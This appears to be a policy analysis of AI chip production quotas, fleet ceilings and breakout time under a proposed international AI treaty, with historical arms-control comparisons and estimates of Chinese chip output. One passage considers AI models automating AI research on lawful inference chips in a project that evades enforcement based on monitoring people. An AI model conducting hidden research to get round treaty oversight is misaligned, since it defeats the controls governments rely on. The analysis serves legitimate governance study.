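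The size of a state's chip fleet depends on service life as much as on output. If the state in the example ran its chips for seven years instead of five, its fleet would grow from 3.75 million to 5.25 million chips with no increase in annual output. To prevent this, the treaty could allow a new chip only when inspectors have certified the destruction of old ones with the same capacity. The draft already requires certificates of destruction, but doesn't make them a condition for producing new chips.

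### Limiting the factories as well

A state that keeps to its quota might still have fabs that could make far more chips. Suppose the fabs in the example could make 3 million chips a year, four times the quota. A wafer spends about three months or more in an advanced fab, and the chips then need packaging and installing, so the first extra chips might arrive four months after a breakout began. In the remaining eight months of the first year, the fabs would make 1.5 million more chips than the quota allows, enlarging the fleet of 3.75 million by 40 percent. Spare capacity would therefore make little difference to a six-month breakout but a large difference to a three-year one.

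A fab could make phone processors, which the draft does not limit, and switch to AI chips when the government decided to leave the treaty. It would probably reach full output sooner than an idle fab, which would have lost staff and would need to adjust its machines. To prevent this, a treaty would have to restrict the production of ordinary electronics, which would harm the public much more than a limit on AI chips.

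Limits on memory and packaging plants would do less damage. An AI chip needs all of its parts, so the step with the least capacity determines how many a state can make. If a state's plants for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging could handle little more than the quota, switching its logic fabs to AI chips would yield few extra working chips. The state would first have to build new plants, which takes longer than raising output at existing ones. The draft's requirement for council consent to equipment sales could help keep these plants small.

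### Ending production altogether

Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, banning all production of new AI chips, as a fallback in case inspectors can't track new chips or prevent smuggling. A ban would remove the need to count new chips, although inspectors would still have to confirm that former AI chip plants had closed or were making only other products. If a fifth of the existing chips wore out each year, none would be left after five years, unless their owners kept old chips running longer.

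Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as a last resort. They think it is feasible because so few firms make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines. However, the firms they name are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. Foreign governments could close those firms' plants without China's consent, but they could close China's own fabs only with its consent or by attacking them.

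Dismantling the supply chain and also scrapping existing chips would increase breakout time the most. The draft treaty suggests that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but this is a judgment with no calculation behind it. A decade seems plausible for a country starting from nothing, but any country that had made chips would still have its engineers' knowledge. Unless the ban extended to phone and car chips, it would also have fabs and machines that it could convert to making AI chips. A ban limited to AI chips would therefore add less than a decade to breakout time, though probably much more than a quota that left the factories running.

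### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how limits on equipment can lengthen breakout time. More centrifuges enrich uranium faster, just as more chips shorten a training run. For ten years, the agreement limited Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges, down from about 19,000, and let it enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. Those had to be IR-1s, its oldest and slowest model, so Iran couldn't get around the limit by installing faster ones. Iran also had to reduce its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, because partly enriched uranium needs less work to reach weapons grade. The US government estimated that Iran had previously needed two or three months to make enough material for one bomb, and would need at least a year under the agreement.

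The agreement also contained a production quota. Iran had to replace broken centrifuges with ones from the thousands it had removed and stored under international monitoring. If fewer than 500 remained in storage, Iran could make new ones, but only about as fast as the old ones broke. A chip quota could copy this rule by allowing replacements for chips that had actually failed, which would avoid arguments about how long chips last.

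The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within its limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then began to break them one at a time. It exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile in July 2019, later installed faster centrifuges, and by April 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days.

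This history partly supports a production quota. The limits on Iran gained time while they were in force, and some of that time remained after Iran started breaking them. But other governments did not use it to restore the limits, and it had been nearly gone for years by the time Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had broken the limits gradually, without a sudden dash that would have forced a decision. A state could exceed a chip quota in the same way, so the parties would need to agree beforehand how large a breach would trigger a response.

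Chip factories might be easier to limit than centrifuge workshops. In July 2020, an explosion that Iran called sabotage wrecked a hall where it assembled advanced centrifuges, and Iran moved the work elsewhere. To replace an advanced chip factory, a state would need a huge cleanroom and hundreds of specialized machines. So if an agreement kept a state's chip industry small and then collapsed, the benefit should last longer than it did in Iran.

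### What a quota costs and what it leaves in place

Under a replacement-level quota, companies could not add chips to serve more customers. If demand for AI keeps growing, this would be a real loss, including of medical and scientific uses that pose little danger. Prices would also rise. Astral Codex Ten guesses that registration and inspection would add a few percent to the price of AI chips, but Plan A doesn't limit chip production. A binding quota would probably add much more.

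The comparison with controlled drugs is useful here too. The essay notes that a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 despite strict regulation, but that patients occasionally face severe shortages of controlled drugs. It doesn't attribute those shortages to production quotas. Still, a regulator who has to estimate a year's legitimate demand in advance will sometimes guess too low, and demand for AI is harder to forecast than demand for an established medicine.

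Better software could make up part of the loss. According to the same essay, the cost of producing a given amount of text with AI has been falling by about 98 percent a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running models, but much of it probably comes from new small models that match older large ones. A training cap and a ban on research would slow that improvement, so prices might not keep falling as fast under a treaty that combined them with a quota.

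Because a quota doesn't cover existing chips, even a strict one would shrink the breakout reserve slowly. Suppose a state has 3.75 million chips, evenly spread in age, and 750,000 wear out each year. If the treaty let it make only half that many replacements, the fleet would take five years to shrink by half. During the first years, most of the breakout reserve would consist of chips made before the quota. A government that saw the treaty coming could also run its fabs at full capacity until it took effect.

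## The case for a ceiling on the number of chips a state holds

A fleet ceiling covers chips that a production quota does not. A state that had bought, smuggled in or stockpiled a large fleet before the treaty took effect would have to reduce it to the agreed total.

### Breakout time depends on the fleet

In a breakout, a state trains with the chips it already has, plus any its factories add before the run ends. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for small clusters, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap in their draft. One million would take about 12 days. A real run would be slower because a million chips work together less efficiently than 16 do, and a breakout would take longer than the final run alone because it involves other work. But a state's past chip production matters only through the chips it has left, so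 it makes sense to limit how many it holds.

By the same arithmetic, a ceiling might have to be very low. A state could hold only about 32,000 H100-equivalents if that run were to take a year. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁹ FLOP instead, a state with a million H100-equivalents would need more than three years to train it. Negotiators worked back from a desired breakout time to a number of centrifuges for Iran, but they couldn't do the same for chips because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

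A ceiling interferes less with factories than a quota does. A fab could raise its yield or move to a faster design, and companies could replace old chips with new ones that use less electricity, as long as the state retired as much computing capacity as it added. A treaty could also limit packaging and memory plants to restrain the spare manufacturing capacity that a ceiling allows.

A ceiling also covers chips that a state didn't make. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese chipmakers supplied 904,000. Chinese customers bought about 460,000 legally from foreign firms, smuggled in about 452,000, and rent about a million in other countries. A quota on Chinese factories would not have covered two-thirds of the total.

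Imports could soon matter more. Under American rules issued in January 2026, Chinese customers may buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimates that this could mean as many as 2 million chips. An H200 is roughly equivalent to one H100, so selling that many would about double the computing capacity inside China without any increase in Chinese production.

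### When inference is itself the danger

A training cap doesn't limit inference, which stops being harmless once a model can do AI research. A company could then run thousands of copies on lawful inference chips to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If the copies made another discovery of that size, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that had previously taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would find no violation.

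The treaty draft bans such research but relies largely on watching people to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so governments can interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Those methods would work badly against a project in which AI did most of the research and few people knew what it was doing.

The draft concedes that such models would require controls on inference too, and that checking whether a use is permitted might become impossible as models improve. AI companies already screen customers' requests for signs of biological weapons work, but it is unclear how much they miss. A ceiling on the number of chips a state holds is a cruder measure. It limits how many copies of a model can run at once, and it doesn't require anyone to read what the model is writing.

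It is hard to say how soon this will matter. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They also cite Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30 percent of the company's code. Microsoft reported that figure itself, and writing code to order is much less demanding than choosing a research question and judging the result. The share is probably higher now that stronger models have appeared, but it is still weak evidence about AI's ability to do research. The case for controlling inference rests more on what models may soon be able to do.

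A ceiling would slow AI research without stopping it. If the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, cutting a state's stock of chips to a tenth would make research about three times slower. That slowdown might help governments a lot if they needed time to respond, but a ceiling near today's levels wouldn't produce it.

### Few proposals include one

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposed agreements into categories, but none of the categories is a limit on how many chips a state may hold. Forethought's suggested ban on building more computing capacity comes close, since it would freeze fleets at their current size, and the LessWrong post on breakout time lists a maximum number of chips per entity. Neither explains how the United States and China would divide the total.

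The closest idea in current American politics is a rule proposed by John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. As Phillips-Robins and Tan describe it, the United States would approve chip exports to China only while American computing capacity was at least ten times China's. The rule would limit China's imports to preserve an American lead, but it would not limit how many chips the United States holds or stop China from making more.

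It is odd that so few proposals set a ceiling, because seven of the eight agreements already include a register of where chips are. A state that has to report every chip is already providing most of the evidence needed to show that it holds no more than it is allowed.

### How a ceiling would work

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state registers its large clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. A ceiling would also require each state to report its total in H100-equivalents, including the chips in small clusters. The draft forbids states to break up clusters to avoid registration, but it doesn't require them to count clusters that were always small. A hundred thousand offices with 15 H100s each would hold 1.5 million unregistered H100s.

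A ceiling would therefore need a record of individual chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving each advanced chip a unique digital identity, recording every transfer, and auditing owners at random. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar register that sellers would have to update with each chip's new owner and location. Scher and colleagues chose not to require a record of every chip, because they expect few to remain unregistered once states have registered the large clusters. A fixed allowance for unregistered chips might be enough for a ceiling.

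A ceiling based on arithmetic speed would not reliably limit inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Under a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents, a state could hold more than six million H20s. That would be sensible if training were the only concern, but not if the ceiling were also meant to limit how many AI researchers a state can run. To limit inference, the ceiling would also have to cap total memory bandwidth.

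Negotiators would also have to agree on how to measure chip speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their 8-bit operations, while the treaty draft defines the unit by 16-bit operations. The results match for a chip that runs about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, as the H100 does, but not for every chip.

A ceiling would require a first count of the chips each state already holds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's public search traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but found the buildings that house only 15 percent of them. The search covered only large sites, and governments with access to sales records and the power to enter buildings should do much better. China's chips would be harder for American inspectors to count. ChinaTalk estimates that the computing capacity available to China is between 1.8 million and 4.8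 million H100-equivalents, so outsiders couldn't tell whether China was keeping to a ceiling of 3 million.

Smuggled chips are a large part of the uncertainty. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies would have to declare these chips, which reached them in breach of American law, and would probably do so only if the American government promised not to punish them or their suppliers.

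For surplus chips, a ceiling could adopt the draft's rule on certified destruction and its ban on salvaging parts without permission. Without the ban, a chipmaker short of high-bandwidth memory might try to reuse the memory stacks. Switching chips off and sealing them in a warehouse would be cheaper, but a government that broke out of the agreement could reinstall them, so stored chips should also count toward the ceiling.

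**Chips abroad.** A treaty could count a chip against the state where it is located, the state whose companies own it, or the state whose companies use it. Location matters most for breakout. If China broke out, Malaysia could cut off a Chinese company's access to a data center in Johor, but not to one in Inner Mongolia. The user matters more for dangerous inference, because rented chips can run AI researchers as well as owned ones. Counting each rented chip against both the host and the user would overstate the world total, but it would stop states from getting around their ceilings by renting chips abroad or hosting them for foreign users.

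Other countries would need ceilings as well. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China, a larger share than China's. If those countries had no limits, American and Chinese companies could move their surplus chips there.

**Military sites.** Armed forces should find a ceiling easier to accept than a training cap, because inspectors would need to know only how many chips a site had, not what the chips were doing. An intelligence agency may be unwilling to disclose even that. The capacity of a site closed to inspectors could instead be estimated from its power supply and counted in full against the ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a closed site of 50 megawatts would count as 50,000. The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt would have to rise as chips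 became more efficient. A government that thought the estimate too high could let inspectors in.

### Dividing the total

Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead over China in computing capacity at roughly ten to one, with a likely range of nine to twelve. A newer estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2026, is lower, at about seven to one. Epoch AI calculated from customs and production records that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

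The ratio of American to Chinese capacity depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 to five American companies and just over 5 percent to Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one. It leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and counts 2.8 million chips for China, out of a world total of 20 million. Even if the United States had all the rest, its lead would be only about six to one. Each government would therefore have a reason to argue for the counting rule that suited it.

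Suppose the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.5 million, a lead of ten to one. These round numbers are close to the published estimates.

| Rule | US ceiling (millions) | China's ceiling (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at China's level | 1.5 | 1.5 | The United States gives up nine-tenths of its fleet |
| Equal, at the US level | 15 | 15 | China may grow tenfold |
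| Equal, in between | 5 | 5 | The United States gives up two-thirds; China may more than triple |
| Fixed ratio, at current levels | 15 | 1.5 | Neither fleet changes, and the gap becomes permanent |
| Fixed ratio, at a tenth of current levels | 1.5 | 0.15 | Both give up nine-tenths, and the gap becomes permanent |

Equal ceilings at China's level would lengthen the American breakout time the most, but it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to them. The United States would have to scrap 13.5 million H100-equivalents. If its lead were seven to one, it would still have to give up 86 percent of its capacity. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 13.5 million H100s would cost over $400 billion, although newer chips provide the same capacity for less money and used chips are worth even less. Private companies own most of the chips. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution lets the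 government take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation, so taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost.

Equal ceilings at the American level would be much easier to agree on, because no state would have to scrap chips. But they wouldn't start to restrict China for years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If China's fleet grew that fast, it would reach the American level after two and a half years, or later if Chinese factories couldn't keep up. Until then, China's breakout reserve would grow just as it would under a training cap alone.

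A fixed ratio at current levels would stop that growth, but China would have to accept a tenth of the American fleet for as long as the treaty lasted. It would also leave the larger danger, the American fleet, in place. In theory, 15 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a day, while China's 1.5 million would take about eight days. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a forbidden model quickly, the American fleet should be reduced first, and a rule that protects the American lead makes that harder.

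The in-between option seems the most promising. American companies could stop adding chips and let old ones wear out while China's fleet grew to the common ceiling. If chips lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, the American fleet would fall from 15 million to 5 million in a little over three years, without anyone destroying a working chip. It would take longer in practice because sales have grown so fast that most of the chips are new. China would also have to trust the United States to keep shrinking its fleet after China's had stopped growing.

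An error in the first count of a state's chips would also last for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that when export rules are based on a yearly estimate of the ratio, chips sold because of a wrong estimate stay in service long after analysts correct it. Under a ceiling, by contrast, a state can be told to scrap its excess chips, but only if the other side can prove they exist.

### The naval treaty and START I

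The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with a similar allocation problem by limiting each state's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American figure but accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A chip treaty could likewise compensate the state with the smaller ceiling, perhaps with access to foreign AI services or an end to some export controls.

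Governments did scrap ships under the treaty. It listed the ships each navy had to give up, and allowed six months to make them unfit for combat and eighteen to finish scrapping them. The signatories also exchanged information about the ships they built as replacements. The treaty had no inspectors, and relied on the fact that battleships take years to build and are difficult to hide. Chips need closer checks, because a truck can carry hundreds of them.

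The limits held for over a decade, but navies shifted their competition to large cruisers. The treaty restricted the size of these ships but not their number, which another treaty limited in 1930. Under a ceiling on chips, states might similarly turn to consumer graphics cards, or to chips that score low in H100-equivalents but run models well.

Japan's inferior ratio was a lasting grievance among its naval officers. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and left the treaty at the end of 1936. The ratio was not the only cause, since Japan was also pursuing an empire in China and the military had gained power at home. But Japan had been allowed 60 percent of the American tonnage. A ratio based on current chip fleets would allow China 10 percent of the American total, and China would have even more reason to leave than Japan had once its factories could support a larger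 fleet.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers with 6,000 warheads. Each had to remove more than four thousand warheads to comply. Equal ceilings were possible because the two arsenals, unlike the American and Chinese chip fleets, were already similar in size. Even so, the negotiations took nine years, with interruptions.

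Its verification methods are more useful to copy. The two governments exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a confidential agreement, and states could declare military data centers in a similar way. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. When the Americans cut up bombers, they left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could see them. Satellites couldn't confirm the destruction of a chip, so inspectors would have to watch it in person.

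START I also shows that a ceiling can work with an approximate unit. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Both sides knew this was inaccurate but accepted it because it was easy to check. H100-equivalents could work the same way if negotiators corrected the worst distortions, such as how the unit counts the H20.

Weapons ceilings had two advantages that a chip ceiling would lack. Limiting battleships and missiles saved governments money, but AI chips earn money for companies, which would lobby against a limit. A missile's destructive power also changes little over ten years, while a chip becomes more useful as training methods improve. If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a fleet of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do after three years what would take about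 40 million today. The ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep breakout time constant, unless the treaty also stopped research into better training methods.

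## How many AI chips China can make

If China broke a treaty, other countries could stop selling it chips the same day, so the growth of its breakout reserve depends mainly on its own factories. Chinese chipmakers don't publish full production figures, so outside analysts estimate production from company announcements, chips they have taken apart, and the supply of parts. Their estimates for 2026 have differed by up to a factor of five.

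### What Huawei makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Half of the 2026 total is one model, the Ascend 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 of these. Epoch AI uses that target in its 2026 estimate, which therefore partly assumes that Huawei meets its plan.

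Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year fit the estimate. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026) puts them at 572,000 AI chips, up from 300,000 a year earlier. To reach the estimate, Huawei would need to ship another 928,000 in the second half, when it planned to begin full-scale deliveries of the 950PR.

The sales figures fit less well. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sells 1.5 million chips, that is only $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory. The revenue forecast may be out of date, since Huawei later raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei may also be making fewer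 chips than it planned.

In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, the company's chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China and that Huawei can't make enough even for Chinese customers, so weak demand isn't limiting production.

### Converting the chips to H100-equivalents

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that Huawei specifies 1,000 trillion for the 950DT, so one 950DT counts as 0.505 H100-equivalents. The 950PR uses the same processor and counts the same. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Subtracting the 950s from Epoch AI's 2026 total of 880,000 H100-equivalents leaves about 0.79 for each 910C, which corresponds to 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

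| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |
| All | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 | |

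Huawei's newer chip, the 950, scores lower than the 910C it replaces. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and its two dies are about 400 square millimeters each because SMIC loses too many large dies to defects.

Chinese companies could have supplied the memory for about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is a better guide than the full total to what Huawei could make in a year without imports. Counting in H100-equivalents also somewhat overstates Huawei's output, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of the same theoretical speed.

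### The next Ascends

At its annual summit in September 2026, Huawei said the 960DT would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Each generation should have roughly twice the computing power of the one before. If so, a 960 would count as about one H100-equivalent, a 970 as two and a 980 as four.

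Doubling the power of each chip every year wouldn't necessarily double China's output of computing power. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the process for the 970 to fit only 20 percent more transistors into a given area. Most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package. A 970 with four times the power of a 950 might need more than three times as much processor area, so the same number of wafers would make far fewer chips. Releasing the 960 early doesn't add wafers or memory either.

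### Other Chinese makers

Cambricon is Huawei's best-known rival among independent Chinese chip designers. Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head, Tencent backs a company called Enflame, and Baidu and ByteDance have their own chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports forecasts by the research firm TrendForce that suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will have 56 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, chips designed by internet companies 23 percent, and foreign suppliers 21 percent, down from 34 percent in 2025.

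Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's output of AI computing power at 80 percent. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, all Chinese makers together would make about 1.1 million. The other firms may produce more than that estimate suggests. Báo Hà Tĩnh gives Huawei 28 percent of chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia 34 percent, which leaves about 770,000 chips for everyone else. Many of those are probably weaker than an Ascend, but no published count shows how much computing power they add.

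Báo Hà Tĩnh's Nvidia figure is also hard to reconcile with Xu's claim, or with the admission by Nvidia's chief executive that the company's share in China had fallen to zero. He might have been counting only official sales of advanced chips, while the shipment figure might include older models or chips that reached China through resellers.

### Processor wafers

SMIC makes the processors on its advanced production lines. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to increase its output in the 7- and 5-nanometer classes fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. The first target implies a starting point of about 20,000 wafers a month.

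Huawei's AI chips probably use less than a quarter of that. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of SMIC's phone processors work. At the same defect rate, about 35 percent of the larger dies would work. One wafer would yield about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips with two dies each, or 20 if a fifth fail in packaging. At 20 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would need about 4,500 wafers a month.

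Phones use more wafers. Huawei shipped nearly 47 million phones in China in 2025. If each had a processor of 137 square millimeters, the size of a recent Huawei phone chip, the processors would have taken about 12,000 wafers a month. This is a rough estimate of the capacity a government could switch from phones to AI chips, since the phones differ. With enough memory, the switch could more than triple Huawei's AI chip output.

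JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for TSMC on a similar process, according to Tom's Hardware. If China switched its phone-chip production lines to AI chips on the day it broke out, the first additional chips would arrive about eight months later.

Processor wafers could become scarcer as more Chinese companies compete for them. In November 2026, the United States restricted Chinese firms' ability to rent foreign data centers and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and Samsung. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money to their own chips. SMIC can't expand fast enough to meet all of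 this demand. The new lines that SMIC is building and two plants that Huawei is adding would ease the shortage, probably in 2027 and 2028 if the machines arrive.

### Yield without extreme ultraviolet machines

SMIC lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds time and another chance of a defect. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that TSMC and Samsung both made 7-nanometer chips this way before they changed machines, so the method can work in mass production. It also cites a *Financial Times* report from early 2025 that the yield of SMIC's Ascend line had risen from 20 to 40 percent.

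More practice could raise yields further at any time, without new machines, and outsiders might not notice. But it would not fit more transistors into each square millimeter of a die. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before the 2030s and expects SMIC to stay at a 5-nanometer equivalent until then.

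Huawei is trying to get around this by stacking one processor on another, which it calls LogicFolding. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its first stacked phone chip is in mass production and has 53.5 percent more transistors in the same area. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1 percent of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimeter dies. Huawei doesn't plan to release a stacked Ascend AI chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030.

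### High-bandwidth memory

Memory currently limits Huawei's AI chip production more than processors do. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and American rules have barred its sale to China since the start of 2025. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity.

Epoch AI relies on forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei would get about 75 percent of the output in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as rivals took more. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with about 120,000 in 2026.

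These forecasts could prove too high. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. But if CXMT solved its manufacturing problems, it could increase its supply several times over without installing more equipment.

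The shortage should ease between 2028 and 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese firms increase their HBM wafer production eighteenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The calculation, which Epoch AI calls rough, assumes specifications for the 980 that Huawei hasn't published. SMIC would also have to supply enough processors. At the 950's yields and transistor densities, even the low end of that range would take about 100,000 wafers a month, which is all the advanced capacity SMIC hopes to have within two years.

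Huawei can also avoid HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950PR's memory transfers only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT's. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input, because slow memory matters less there.

### Stockpiled and smuggled parts

Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the American ban took effect, enough for one to two million Huawei Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimates that Huawei also received more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. At two dies per 910C, that would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, so Chinese output could fall in 2027 until CXMT makes enough HBM to replace it.

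Smuggled memory could fill some of the gap. Epoch AI estimates the size of this trade from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung parts, and calls the result highly speculative. It also calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, output that year would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents. That memory would cost over $40 billion, and a trade of that size would be very hard to hide. If the United States lifted its ban on memory sales, Huawei could buy the same parts openly, which is probably the fastest way China's output could grow.

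### Foreign machines and servicing

Chinese fabs run largely on foreign machines that need spare parts and maintenance. In 2022, the United States ordered American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. As of early 2025, the Netherlands and Japan had restricted parts and upgrades but still let their companies service machines already in Chinese fabs. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers they had trained would quickly replace them, and foreign governments would lose a useful source of information about what the fabs were doing.

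A ban on servicing is one of the few outside measures that could shrink existing Chinese production as well as slow its expansion, but it would work less well each year as Chinese toolmakers improve. Packaging equipment is easier for China to get. Epoch AI finds that American controls don't cover most of the machines used to bond stacked chips. It also finds that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

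Washington could loosen or tighten the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes one future in which it trades them away in a deal with China and another in which it enforces them strictly, but treats an outcome in between as more likely.

### Why the estimates differ

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026 unless smuggling or CXMT made up for the shortage of HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is five times as high, although it counts only 320,000 chips that use HBM made or smuggled in 2026. The difference comes from 910Cs built with memory that Huawei already had and from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM and which an estimate based on HBM supply therefore misses.

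The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested the assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It called these numbers very aggressive and said the first was double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000. Even so, the Council's main conclusion has held up. With two million chips, Huawei would have produced 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's figure is slightly lower.

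David Feith, a former US official, gave a lower figure in testimony in June 2026. He cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would then be 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total. In an earlier analysis, the institute had put China's output at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

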